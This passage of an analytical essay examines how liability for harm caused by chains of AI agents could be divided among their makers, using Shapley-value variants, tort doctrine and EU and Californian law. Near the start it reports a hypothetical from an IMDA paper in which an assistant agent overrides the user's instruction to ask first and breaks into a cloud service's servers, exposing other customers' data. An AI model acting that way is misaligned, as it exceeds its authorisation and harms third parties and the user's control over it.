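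A case from *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), illustrates the difference. The paper summarises discussions among more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives. A user called Alice asks a personal-assistant agent to book a class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her payment details, but the cloud service that stores it is down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to ask her before any high-impact action, but it reasons that she is asleep and that the class might soon be full, so it breaks into the service's servers. This causes further downtime and exposes other customers' data.

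The agent could not have done this without the software that clicks and types in its browser. If the reference behaviour is "nothing", the ordinary Shapley value therefore assigns the maker of that software as much liability as any other indispensable participant. The working group pointed out that the software had worked correctly, and mainly asked whether its maker should have added safeguards against the actions that led to the break-in. The group also considered the model developer's training and guardrails, the assistant seller's testing and controls for human approval, and what a reasonable non-technical user would have done in Alice's place.

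A harm function based on competent substitutes partly accounts for this, because an agent that behaves as well as its substitute adds no harm. But it leaves out contracts. Suppose R's maker had told the company in writing that R does not verify account numbers, and the company had accepted that risk in return for a lower price. The harm table would stay the same, but a court might well reach a different result.

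Fault-based rules, however, have a serious gap. The working group accepted that the break-in in Alice's case could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care. Under negligence law, nobody would then owe the victims anything. Strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, would close the gap. Victims could claim against any firm in a defined group, and the firms would then settle their shares among themselves, partly according to how much control each had. Alternatively, a firm that has the money or is closest to the victim could pay first. Members disagreed about whether strict liability suits AI agents, and some worried that it would treat careful firms like careless ones.

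### But-for causation and joint liability

Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's careless conduct. In the United States, the claimant normally has to show that it probably would not have.

In the supplier payment, a competent retriever would have lowered the chance of a loss from 82 to 27 in 100. If more careful work never causes a loss that would otherwise have been avoided, a competent retriever would have prevented 55 of every 82 losses, or 67 percent. A competent executor would have prevented 61 percent, and a competent drafter 49 percent. A court that applied the test strictly to these numbers would hold the makers of R and E liable but not D's maker, although the ordinary Shapley value assigns D 27 percent of the harm.

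Under joint and several liability, the company could then collect the whole €100,000 from either of the two liable firms, and that firm could seek contribution from the other. Under several liability, each firm owes the company only its own share.

The difference matters most when a firm is bankrupt. Suppose a court assigns 60 percent to R's maker and 40 percent to E's maker, and R's maker has no money left. Under several liability, the company recovers only €40,000, a kind of shortfall that *Efficiency of sharing liability rules* describes for environmental damage. Under joint and several liability, E's maker pays the full €100,000 and has little hope of recovering the other €60,000. A Shapley value can supply the percentages, but it doesn't determine who should bear the risk that a firm can't pay.

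US courts sometimes make this depend on whether they can divide the harm. In *Burlington Northern v United States*, as quoted in *In Re Methyl Tertiary Butyl Ether Litigation*, the Supreme Court held that each party owes only the portion it caused if there is a reasonable basis for division. If the harm is "single and indivisible", each party is liable for all of it. A firm might offer a Shapley calculation as the reasonable basis and so avoid paying for a bankrupt partner. This argument would be weak for the supplier payment, because 0.20 of the 0.80 comes from agents acting alone and the other 0.60 arises only when two or three of them fail together. The Shapley value splits that 0.60 by a rule of fairness, without establishing who caused which piece of it.

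### Two steps of apportionment

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is a summary of US accident law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Its volume on apportionment, published in 2000, recommends dividing damages in two steps, first by causation and then by responsibility.

Ferey and Dehez discuss one of its examples. A careless driver hits a guardrail, a defective latch lets a door open, and a passenger is thrown out and injured. The jury first estimates what injuries the passenger would have suffered if the door had stayed shut, and the driver alone is liable for those. The driver and the car's manufacturer both caused the additional injury, so the jury assigns each a percentage of responsibility for it. If the jury applied a single set of percentages to the whole injury, the manufacturer might have to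 pay for harm its latch did not cause.

The first step requires the same kind of estimate as a harm function, and courts have long made such estimates. In *Dillon v Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed wires that an electric company had carelessly left exposed, and was electrocuted. The fall would probably have killed or badly injured him anyway, so the New Hampshire court limited the company's liability to what his prospects for life and health were worth once he had begun to fall.

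### Liability as a cooperative game

Ferey and Dehez argue that the Restatement's two steps amount to a weighted Shapley value. In their liability games, $v(S)$ is the potential damage of a group $S$, meaning the damage its members would have caused without the others.

They then set two limits on what a court may order. Every group of wrongdoers should pay at least the damage it would have caused without the others, and at most the damage its participation added. If $x_i$ is the amount that wrongdoer $i$ pays and the payments add up to $v(N)$, the limits are

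$$v(S)\le\sum_{i\in S}x_i\le v(N)-v(N\setminus S)\quad\text{for every group }S.$$

Game theorists call the set of divisions that satisfy these limits the core. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) calls these divisions acceptable judgments because no group of wrongdoers can object to them.

For the supplier payment, the limits put R's share between 0.10 and 0.55, D's between 0.05 and 0.40, and E's between 0.05 and 0.50. Each pair of agents must also pay at least the harm it would have done alone. The ordinary Shapley value, the precedence Shapley value and the Myerson value all pass this test, so it gives no basis to choose among them. It rules out charging the whole 0.80 to one decisive agent, since no agent added more than 0.55.

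The court chooses among the acceptable judgments by applying the second step of the Restatement, using the weights that Ferey and Dehez attach to each party's fault. A heavier weight increases a party's share of the damage it caused with others, but not of damage it had no part in.

### Damage that grows step by step

Their main model, the sequential liability game, covers accidents in which each wrongdoer makes the damage worse. The first causes damage $d_1$, the second adds $d_2$, and so on. A later wrongdoer causes nothing unless all the earlier ones have acted. With three wrongdoers, the potential damage is $d_1$ for the first alone or with the third, $d_1+d_2$ for the first and second, $d_1+d_2+d_3$ for all three, and zero for every other group.

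The Shapley value of this game splits each added damage equally among everyone who has acted wrongfully up to that point:

$$x_1=d_1+\tfrac12 d_2+\tfrac13 d_3,\qquad x_2=\tfrac12 d_2+\tfrac13 d_3,\qquad x_3=\tfrac13 d_3.$$

For the supplier payment, the amounts are as follows.

| Added damage | R pays | D pays | E pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 at R's step | 0.100 | – | – |
| 0.20 at D's step | 0.100 | 0.100 | – |
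| 0.50 at E's step | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Total | 0.367 | 0.267 | 0.167 |

The precedence Shapley value uses the same three additions but assigns each one to the agent that made it. The sequential game gives the same amounts as the permission value because both count an agent's harm only if every agent upstream of it has failed.

That assumption doesn't quite fit the supplier payment. In the original table, D and E cause a harm of 0.25 even with a competent retriever, but the sequential game sets that harm to zero. Ferey and Dehez note a similar problem with asbestos, where removing one firm's exposure does not stop later exposures from raising the risk of disease. For such cases they suggest estimating the expected damage for every coalition, as in the original table. This takes more work than the sequential game, which needs only one figure per wrongdoer.

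In the sequential game, Ferey and Dehez prove that the Shapley value is the only efficient rule with two further properties:

- Upstream independence: nobody's payment depends on how much damage earlier wrongdoers added.
- Zero immediate damage: if a wrongdoer adds no damage at its own step, it pays the same as the next wrongdoer.

The proof works backwards from E. If only E's step added damage, R, D and E would each pay a third of it under the property of zero immediate damage. Upstream independence means that E must still pay a third of the damage it added when R and D have also added damage. The same argument determines D's payment, and efficiency requires R to pay the rest.

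On a chain, the precedence Shapley value also has efficiency and upstream independence, so the two rules differ only over zero immediate damage. Suppose R adds 0.10, D adds nothing at its own step, and E adds 0.70, which D could have prevented by being careful. The sequential rule charges D and E 0.233 each, while the precedence Shapley value charges D nothing and E 0.70. Anyone who thinks D should pay for making E's mistake possible has a reason to prefer the sequential rule.

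US courts have reached both kinds of result. In *Prospectus Alpha Navigation v North Pacific Grain Growers*, a ship's crew carelessly started a fire, and the dock's owner sent the ship away before the fire was completely out. The court held the dock owner liable for all the further damage, a result similar to the precedence Shapley value. The Restatement's reporters criticised the ruling because the further damage would not have happened without the original fire. In *Ravo v Rogatnick*, a case about successive medical injuries, a New York court reasoned that the first wrongdoer may be liable for all the damage, but a later one only for making it worse.

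The weights allow for positions between these. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the payments are

$$x_1=d_1+\frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2}d_2+w_1d_3,\qquad x_2=\frac{w_2}{w_1+w_2}d_2+w_2d_3,\qquad x_3=w_3d_3.$$

Suppose a court finds R's maker 20 percent responsible, D's maker 30 percent and E's maker 50 percent. R's maker is liable for 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.28, D's maker for 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.27 and E's maker for 0.25. If the court shifted almost all the weight at each step to whoever acted last, the result would approach the precedence Shapley value, which holds the latest wrongdoer wholly responsible for each addition. R's maker would want to know what misconduct by the others justified that division.

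### When either failure would have been enough

The but-for test of causation fails when harm is overdetermined. In an example from the Restatement, two campers each fail to put out a campfire, and the fires spread, merge and destroy a hunting lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. A strict but-for test would excuse both campers, because each can truthfully argue that the lodge would have burned down anyway. The Restatement treats both as causes.

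According to Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, the problem arises because the test checks only whether the harm would disappear if one wrongdoer were removed from the full group. A wrongdoer may make no difference to the full group but a large difference to a smaller one. The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test allows for this by counting conduct as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Each campfire counts as a cause under this test because it is enough to destroy the lodge by itself.

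The NESS test identifies causes but does not measure their contributions. Ferey and Dehez measure them with the ordinary Shapley value, which assigns each camper half the loss. In a pipeline where R's failure and D's failure were each enough to lose the money, the precedence Shapley value would instead assign the whole loss to R's maker, because the loss would already be complete when D joined.

In another of their examples, fish in a pond die if the water contains more than 75 units of a chemical. Firm 1 releases 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 release 30 each. The fish would die if firm 1 and either other firm released the chemical, but not if only firms 2 and 3 did. Under a but-for test, only firm 1 is liable. The ordinary Shapley value assigns two thirds of the damage to firm 1 and one sixth to each of the others, which Ferey and Dehez consider fairer.

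This result conflicts with Ferey and Dehez's own account of acceptable judgments. Firms 1 and 2 would have caused the whole damage without firm 3, so together they must pay at least all of it, which leaves nothing for firm 3 to pay. Firm 2 owes nothing for the same reason. The only acceptable judgment therefore charges firm 1 for everything, which they say "could hardly be considered fair". With the two fires, no judgment is acceptable, because each camper would have to pay for the whole lodge. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge this and still recommend that each camper pay half. The core supports the Shapley value when damage grows step by step or requires every wrongdoer, but not when some of the failures were unnecessary for the damage.

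### Has a court used a Shapley share?

None of the rulings or laws discussed here uses a Shapley calculation to divide damages. In *Webb v Barclays Bank*, the case of the fall and the unnecessary amputation, the English judges reached a result that matches a weighted Shapley value, but they did so by judging how responsible the bank and the hospital trust were for the amputation.

The match is also only weak evidence that judges follow Shapley's reasoning, because every acceptable judgment in a sequential liability game corresponds to some set of weights. Any ruling that charged the bank for at least the whole fall, and the trust for some or none of the amputation, would have matched as well. A stronger test would check whether similar cases have similar weights. According to the French research agency ANR, which funded the work, Ferey and Dehez's project was meant to test its theory against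 a database of French appeal rulings.

French law may suit a Shapley share better. In a preface to Ferey and Dehez's paper, the economist Bruno Deffains writes that liable parties who were at fault contribute according to the gravity and causal role of what they did. If nobody was at fault, they contribute according to causal role alone, or equally if causal roles cannot be compared. Judges who have to compare causal roles need some way to measure them. Economists have also proposed using Shapley shares to divide the compensation that members of a price-fixing cartel owe jointly, as in *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023).

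### The law for AI agents in December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive explicitly counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, one of the directive's recitals states that developers of AI systems should be treated as manufacturers. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

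The directive would not help the company in the supplier payment. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover money sent to a fraudster. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about agents that firms sell under their own brand, and reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent to the client. Who bears such losses still depends on contracts and national law.

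Suppose instead that the three agents manage a private patient's medicine. R reads the prescription, D calculates the dose, and E sets a pump that gives her an overdose. If one firm sells the whole system, she can claim against that firm, and also against the maker of a defective agent that the firm built into it. Several rules in the directive then affect who pays:

- She can hold all the liable firms jointly and severally liable, and none can reduce what it owes her by pointing to a third party's conduct or to a contract.
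- If her claim is plausible, a court can order the firms to disclose relevant evidence. It must presume a defect or causal link that she shows to be likely if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The firms can try to rebut this.
- The maker of a component escapes liability if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from its manufacturer's instructions.
- A firm that has compensated her can seek contributions from the others under national law. It cannot do so against a small software supplier if it agreed by contract to waive that right.

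The European Parliament and Council therefore settled what the patient can claim, but left the division among the firms mostly to national law. A national court could use Shapley shares to make that division, though the directive doesn't require it. A court deciding whether an agent is defective must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with it, and whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The second consideration could count against an agent meant to check other agents' work.

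The EU has no matching law for claims based on fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault and causation easier to prove, but it later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of suppliers. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split over reviving such rules.

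The EU AI Act sets duties for firms but does not divide damages among them. Under Article 25, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties. The provider and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. These agreements could later help a court determine which firm controlled what. Authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026), but the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

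California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Srinivasan, it bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In *Mobley v Workday*, which IMDA also cites, a federal court in California let a discrimination claim proceed in 2024 on the theory that a seller of hiring software had acted as an agent of the employers using it. The law and the ruling both expose firms to claims, but neither provides a formula for dividing damages among several developers.

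Most members of IMDA's working group thought that existing contract and negligence law could handle many cases involving AI agents in Singapore. The country's product liability rules are narrow and do not cover losses from AI. The closest precedent is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which a technical fault led two trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The party seeking to reverse the trades had to show that the other side knew of the mistake. The majority of the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program and upheld the trades. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have recognised a mistake. Neither approach transfers easily to a language-model agent, because the programmer may never have contemplated the agent's choice, and the dissenting approach would make it harder for firms to know whether a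 deal was final.

### Rules written for a single agent

Srinivasan argues that AB 316, the EU AI Act and most legal scholarship assume a single agent with an identifiable developer, acting for a person who authorised it. This assumption fails when one firm's agent chooses another firm's agent during a task. Srinivasan identifies three legal doctrines that are hard to apply in such cases.

Courts normally treat the maker of a component differently from the firm that assembles the finished product. If an agent selects components while it works, its developer may count as the assembler even though it did not know in advance which ones the agent would choose. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer is liable for a component only if it integrated the component itself or authorised or consented to the integration, and it is unclear whether building an agent that can recruit other agents amounts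 to consent.

A second doctrine, *respondeat superior*, makes an employer or other principal liable for what someone does on its behalf. The principal must have authorised the action, but a company may not know which agents another agent called on its behalf. A third doctrine, which covers harm caused by several wrongdoers, could apply to a group of developers, but the victim would still need evidence of what passed between the agents, and many systems don't record this.

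Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff, recording the instructions, the output and the identity of the agent's developer. This would help under any of the rules for dividing harm, because a court must identify a firm before it can hold it liable. But the court would still have to estimate what a careful agent would have done with the same input, which the log would not show.

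Srinivasan also wants legislators to choose a liability rule for agents from different firms, such as joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. The presumption would give victims a clear first defendant, and the developer could protect itself by limiting which agents its agent may call.

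It would not help in the supplier payment example, where no agent chose the others. If the company connected R, D and E itself and never tested them together, a court might hold it partly responsible for its own loss. Ferey and Dehez handle this by making the victim a player and deducting its share from its compensation. The company would then be a fourth player, and the harm table would need eight more rows to show what would have happened if it had tested the pipeline properly.

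## Whether an agent's place in the pipeline shows its responsibility

A court can read contracts and ask what each agent was for before it decides what the makers of R and E owe. The precedence Shapley value uses only the harm function and the arrows of the dependency graph, so it ignores contracts and the agents' purposes, as an example with two agents shows.

Suppose R passes its output straight to E, and the company owes a penalty of 1 if it pays a supplier late. Each agent takes a day longer than a competent one would. If the schedule has one day of slack, the two delays are jointly necessary for the penalty, because neither alone would make the payment late. If the schedule has no slack, the penalty is overdetermined, because either delay would have been enough.

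| | R joins first | E joins first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day of slack | R 0, E 1 | R 1, E 0 | ½ each |
| No slack | R 1, E 0 | R 0, E 1 | ½ each |

The precedence Shapley value counts only the order in which R joins first. With a day of slack, E's maker bears the whole penalty, and with no slack, R's maker does. The agents behaved identically in both cases, and only the supplier's deadline differed.

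The pair's dividend is +1 with slack and −1 without it. The agent that joins last receives this dividend, as a charge if it is positive and as a discount if it is negative. In the original supplier payment, every joint dividend is positive, so reversing the order moves the joint harm upstream, raising R's amount from 0.10 to 0.55 and lowering E's from 0.50 to 0.05. D stays at 0.20 only because its dividends with R and with E both happen to be 0.15.

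A different order would not remove the reversal. Suppose the company owes money to two suppliers, one with a day of slack and one with none. A delay by either R or E alone costs 1, and both delays together cost 2. Each agent therefore adds 1 in either order, and any rule with efficiency, linearity and the null player property must charge each of them 1. By linearity, R's shares of the two penalties must add up to 1. An arbiter who excuses R's maker completely in one case must therefore charge it the whole penalty in the other, and R's share can be the same in both cases only if it is one half.

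The remaining axioms do not favour any one order. Lee and colleagues cite the game theorist Robert Weber's theorem that a rule has efficiency, linearity, the null player property and monotonicity if and only if it averages marginal contributions over orders with some set of probabilities. If R joins first with probability $w$, its maker pays $1-w$ of the penalty with slack and $w$ of the penalty without it. Every $w$ from 0 to 1 satisfies the axioms, so supporters of the precedence Shapley value need another reason to set $w$ to 1.

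### Arrows that carry no influence

Heskes and colleagues object that adding an arrow that has no effect can still change a value restricted to certain orders. Their example is a model with two yes-or-no features that outputs 1 if the features differ and 0 if they match. All four combinations are equally likely, so the average output is ½. When the features differ, the output is ½ above average, and each feature gets ¼.

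Now suppose somebody declares the first feature to be a cause of the second, with a causal strength of zero. The data and the model stay the same, but the first feature must now join first. Knowing it alone does not help predict the output, so it gets 0 and the second feature gets the full ½.

Heskes and colleagues also varied the strength of the link, $\epsilon$, and trained neural networks on simulated data for each strength. When both features are 0, the output is below average, so the two values sum to a negative number. In theory, the ordinary average over both orders, applied to their causal value function, gives −¼ to the first feature and $\epsilon/2-$¼ to the second. As the link weakens, both values approach −¼, the same result as with no link. The order-restricted values are 0 and $\epsilon/2-$½, so they approach 0 and −½ as the link weakens, then jump to −¼ each when it disappears.

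The same can happen in a pipeline. Suppose a name checker (C) and a fraud checker (F) work in parallel, and the money is lost only if both fail. With no arrow between them, each checker's maker answers for half the loss. An engineer then forwards C's report to F, although the report contains nothing F can use. This adds an arrow from C to F, so F's maker now answers for the whole loss. If the engineer had sent F's report to C instead, C's maker would answer for it. The harm function is the same in all three arrangements.

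An arbiter can tell from a log that F received the report, but not whether the report influenced F. The arbiter could delete arrows whose influence falls below some threshold, but the shares would still jump when an arrow's influence crossed it. The version by Lee and colleagues that penalises orders instead of forbidding them could make the change gradual, if someone measured each arrow's influence and based the penalty on it.

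F may be at fault for ignoring the report, however. If a competent fraud checker would have found a warning in it and stopped the payment, the arrow marks an opportunity that F missed. The investigator should then measure the report's influence on a competent substitute for F, since a careless agent can make any arrow look weak by ignoring what it receives. Either way, the investigator has to know what a good agent would have done with the report, which the arrow does not show.

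### Agents that add nothing

Harmless agents can also change the shares. In the earlier four-task example, the useless task 3 changes the shares of tasks 1 and 4 from 1/3 and 2/3 to 1/5 and 4/5.

This happens because task 3 fits into some orders in more places than others. Without it, the admissible orders are 1-2-4, 2-1-4 and 2-4-1, and task 1 comes last in one of the three. Task 3 can go before or after task 4 in the first two orders, but only at the end of the third, because it must follow task 1. The two orders ending in task 4 therefore count twice each, and the one ending in task 1 counts once. An agent that only archived the output of two others would have the same effect on how their makers shared a loss.

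Counting also explains the larger distortion that Algaba and van den Brink found, in which a line of useless players downstream of one of two necessary players cuts that player's share to $1/m$, where $m$ is the total number of players. The necessary player and the useless ones behind it join in a fixed order, and the other necessary player can join at any of $m$ places. The player at the head of the line completes the pair only if the other joined first, which happens in one of the $m$ possible orders. The same counting applies to two agents that must both fail for a loss to occur. With ten agents in all, the one at the head of the line pays 10 percent and the other pays 90 percent, even if nobody added the harmless agents to shift liability.

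Under the hierarchical solution, the remedy that Algaba and colleagues propose, the three orders of tasks 1, 2 and 4 count once each, whether or not task 3 exists. This solution is one member of a larger family of rules. Each rule uses a power measure $p$, which gives every agent in a group $S$ a number that depends only on the arrows within $S$, and divides the group's dividend in proportion:

$$H_i^p(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{p_i(S)}{\sum_{j\in S}p_j(S)}\,\Delta_v^G(S).$$

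The sum runs over feasible coalitions. In the supplier payment, these are R alone (with a dividend of 0.10), R and D (0.20), and all three agents (0.50). The table applies three power measures to these dividends. The first gives the hierarchical solution, and the third is only an illustration.

| Power of an agent within a group | R | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of admissible orders in which it joins last | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
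| Equal for all members | 0.367 | 0.267 | 0.167 |
| Number of members it can affect, including itself | 0.483 | 0.233 | 0.083 |

Equal power gives the same amounts as the permission value and as Ferey and Dehez's rule for damage that grows step by step. All three rows use the same graph and harm figures, and adding harmless agents at the end of the pipeline would not change any of them. An arbiter who accepts the graph therefore still has to decide what kind of power should count. Algaba and colleagues show that only the first measure satisfies a set of four axioms, one of which gives zero power to any agent that has another agent downstream. Someone who doubts that E should be responsible for the whole 0.50 will doubt this axiom for the same reason.

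Algaba and colleagues also argue that an agent that adds nothing at its own step may deserve a share for making others' work possible. Task 2, for example, is null under Faigle and Kern's definition, yet task 4 could not start without it. Algaba and colleagues require a share of zero only for agents they call irrelevant, which are null and have only null agents downstream, so a rule may reward task 2. The hierarchical solution still gives it nothing, whereas equal power gives tasks 1, 2 and 4 a third each.

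The argument is harder to apply to harm. In the late-payment example with one day of slack, suppose R and E each lose a day in one incident, while in another R is on time and E loses two days. In both incidents, R alone causes no penalty and the two agents together cause a penalty of 1, so the precedence Shapley value charges the whole penalty to E's maker. R is a null agent in both, even though it was slow in the first and faultless in the second.

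Charging R for enabling E's work would be unfair in the second incident and might be reasonable in the first. To tell them apart, an investigator has to ask how much loss E's conduct would have caused if the retriever had been on time. It would have caused none in the first incident and a loss of 1 in the second. This amount is the value of the coalition containing only E, which is not feasible. Supporters of admissible orders see never having to estimate such values as an advantage.

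### Finding root causes

Researchers who use these values to explain predictions have faced a similar difficulty. They abandoned symmetry mainly because ordinary Shapley values, as *Beyond Shapley* notes, may fail to distinguish heavily correlated features.

Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, examined what happens when features do more than repeat each other. They measured a feature's contribution by how much knowing it reduces the variance of the quantity $T$ that a model predicts. If $L(X)$ is the reduction from knowing $X$, the interaction between two features is

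$$W(X_1;X_2)=L(X_1,X_2)-L(X_1)-L(X_2).$$

When $X_1$ joins first, it gets $L(X_1)$ and $X_2$ gets $L(X_2)+W$. If the features carry mostly the same information, $W$ is negative and the first feature benefits from its position, as intended. But if the features together carry information that neither carries alone, $W$ is positive and the second feature gets the whole surplus.

In one example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, follow the standard normal distribution, and determine $T=(2X_1+2X_2)^2$. The two features are interchangeable in the formula. The variance of $T$ is 128, and knowing $X_1$ reduces it by 32, so $X_1$ gets 32 and $X_2$ gets the remaining 96, three times as much. If $T$ is instead the product $X_1X_2$, $X_2$ gets all the credit.

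Kelen and colleagues then add a real causal link by setting $X_2=X_1+2Y$, where $Y$ is independent noise, and $T=(X_1+X_2)^2$. The credit is again split one to three between the root cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$. They conclude that the method is not always reliable for root-cause analysis.

They also found such interactions in real data. In a dataset on violent crime in American communities, the share of residents aged 12 to 29 alone reduced the variance in crime rates by 7.58 percent, and the share of men who had never married alone reduced it by 9.22 percent. Together they reduced it by 22.70 percent, even though their strong correlation of 0.79 would suggest that they mostly repeat each other. Whichever feature was added second therefore got far more credit than it would have alone.

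Kelen and colleagues propose generalised additive models as a remedy. These models add up a separate function of each feature, so they leave out most effects that exist only in combination. With such a model, the two features in the crime data reduced the variance by 10.83 percent and the second no longer gained from its position, but the pair lost about half of its predictive power.

An arbiter has no such option, because the losses have already happened. In the supplier payment, most of the harm comes from agents failing together, and a model that left this out would not describe the incident. If the harm were additive, every order would produce the same shares, and the arbiter would not need to choose an order.

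The problem was much smaller in a dataset from mobile phone networks, where experts had drawn the causal graph for ten groups of variables. Effects that existed only in combination across groups accounted for 2.8 of the 52.1 points by which the features reduced the variance. Kelen and colleagues consider asymmetric values highly effective when such effects are absent. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) recommends the method as an "honest importance metric" for data with very many features. The method is poorly suited to a pipeline with checkers, though, because companies add a checker so that a loss requires more than one failure.

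Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, identify a different inconsistency. In their main example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who has eaten breakfast. Diabetes and breakfast both raise glucose. Ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes, because it offers another explanation for a high reading. Adding breakfast before glucose removes this false association. Of the existing causal methods they compared, only a modified form of asymmetric Shapley values handled the example correctly.

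The difficulty appears when a third variable lies between a feature and the target. Suppose $X$ affects $M$, and $M$ affects the target $Y$. $X$ joins first and gets credit for the information it provides about $Y$. In what Martin and Haufe call an anti-causal setting, the effects run the other way, from $Y$ to $M$ to $X$. $M$ then joins first and already contains all the information $X$ could provide about $Y$, so $X$ gets zero credit as a distant symptom, even if it is as informative as it was as a distant cause.

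This is a minor problem when the precedence Shapley value is used to divide a loss, because the loss always lies downstream of the agents. It matters more to an investigator working backwards from symptoms. If a fault in R produced an odd log entry, which then produced an alert from the bank, the alert would get no credit as evidence of the fault. Martin and Haufe's alternative treats the two directions more consistently, but it could not divide the €100,000 because its amounts do not generally add up to the total.

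### What a duty to check adds

Supporters of the precedence Shapley value can reply that the order of work matters morally, because a later agent had the chance to correct what came before. Their argument fits the order in which R joins first. With a day of slack, E could still have met the deadline after R's delay, so E's maker pays. With no slack, the deadline was already lost when E began, so R's maker pays. The argument is weaker in this second case, because E's delay would also have caused the penalty by itself, yet E's maker pays nothing.

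One could also argue that the earlier agent set the course and should bear more of the loss. Frye and colleagues appeal to this idea when they favour root causes. But charging R in both cases requires E to join first when there is slack and R to join first when there is none, so no single order does it. Averaging over both orders charges R half each time. No rule with efficiency, linearity and the null player property can charge R more than half in both cases, because R's two shares must add up to 1. Psychology does not settle the matter either. Besides the tendency to blame root causes, Heskes and colleagues mention a theory that people judge causation by imagining different possible scenarios, which fits an average over orders better.

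The argument from checking is therefore the better argument for the precedence Shapley value, but it depends on what E was supposed to do, and the graph shows only what E received. Suppose R supplies a forged account number that a competent retriever would have rejected, E passes it on, and the company loses 1. The arrow from R to E is the same in every row of the next table.

| What a competent agent would have done | Precedence Shapley value | Ordinary Shapley value |
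|---|---|---|
| E's job is only to send payments, so a competent executor would also have sent the money | R 1, E 0 | R 1, E 0 |
| E's job includes checking, and a competent executor would catch 60 percent of such forgeries | R 0.4, E 0.6 | R 0.7, E 0.3 |
| E's job includes checking, and a competent executor would catch every such forgery | R 0, E 1 | R 0.5, E 0.5 |
| R's maker has validly handed the duty to verify numbers to E's maker, and a competent executor would catch every such forgery | R 0, E 1 | R 0, E 1 |

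In the last row, a competent retriever would have passed the number on too, because verifying it was no longer R's job. R therefore adds nothing in either order.

The duty to check comes from a contract, the law or normal trade practice. It affects the calculation through the choice of a competent substitute, and it affects the ordinary Shapley value as well. The two rules agree when E had no duty to check or when E's maker had taken over the whole duty, but they disagree when both agents had a duty and both failed in it.

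In those cases, restricting the orders adds the premise that R's maker should answer only for the forgeries that would have got past a competent check. That is reasonable if the company or E's maker agreed to it. Otherwise it is much harder to defend, because companies usually add a second check in case the first agent fails, not to let the first agent be careless. The premise also weakens one of the advantages claimed for the precedence Shapley value, because R's maker needs to know what the executor's job will be, even if it doesn't need to know who will build the executor.

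Frye and colleagues also relied on a similar judgment from outside the causal graph. In the simulated university admissions described earlier, they let department choice join before gender because they treated it as a "resolving variable", their term for something that gender may influence and that may itself legitimately influence admission. The graph contains an arrow from gender to department, but the user has to make the moral judgment about whether that route is fair. In a pipeline, a contract that makes E responsible for everything it sends could supply this kind of judgment.

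Deciding whether an agent set the course also requires information from outside the graph. R might be a search tool that supplies a number, or a supervising agent that tells D and E what to do and can veto the payment. Both would sit at the start of the same chain, so an arbiter who has only the graph cannot tell which one the company built. According to the summary of *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*, Faigle and Kern's 1992 paper, the precedence Shapley value and the permission value "reflect complementary interpretations of the precedence constraints". In the supplier payment, R belongs to every feasible coalition under either interpretation, but its share of responsibility is 0.100 if the arrows mean only that others used its work and 0.367 if they mean that others needed its approval.

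## Whether the harm without an agent can be measured

Whatever the arrows mean, someone has to fill in the harm table. For the supplier payment, seven of its eight rows describe runs that never took place. The run with the real R, D and E happened only once, so its figure of 82 in 100 is also an estimate. The rival approaches need such estimates too. An arbiter looking for the earliest correctable mistake has to judge whether a correct action would have saved the money, and a court asking whether the loss would have happened but for a firm's carelessness has to judge a run that nobody has seen.

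### Ways of taking an agent out

An investigator can delete an agent and run the others without it, but the remaining agents then work in conditions nobody built them for. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, rejects deletion for this reason. In a companion study of the internal parts of language models, Mahale compared pairs of defensible analyses that differed in how they removed a part and in six other choices. The conclusion flipped in 73.2 percent of the pairs.

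A neutral placeholder fills the agent's slot. Li and colleagues used filler text of the same length. In a pipeline, the placeholder might be a template that copies an account number into a payment instruction.

A substitute does the agent's job in its own way. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, keep an agent's role, instructions and tools and replace only the language model behind it. The substitute may be weaker than the original, about as good, or better.

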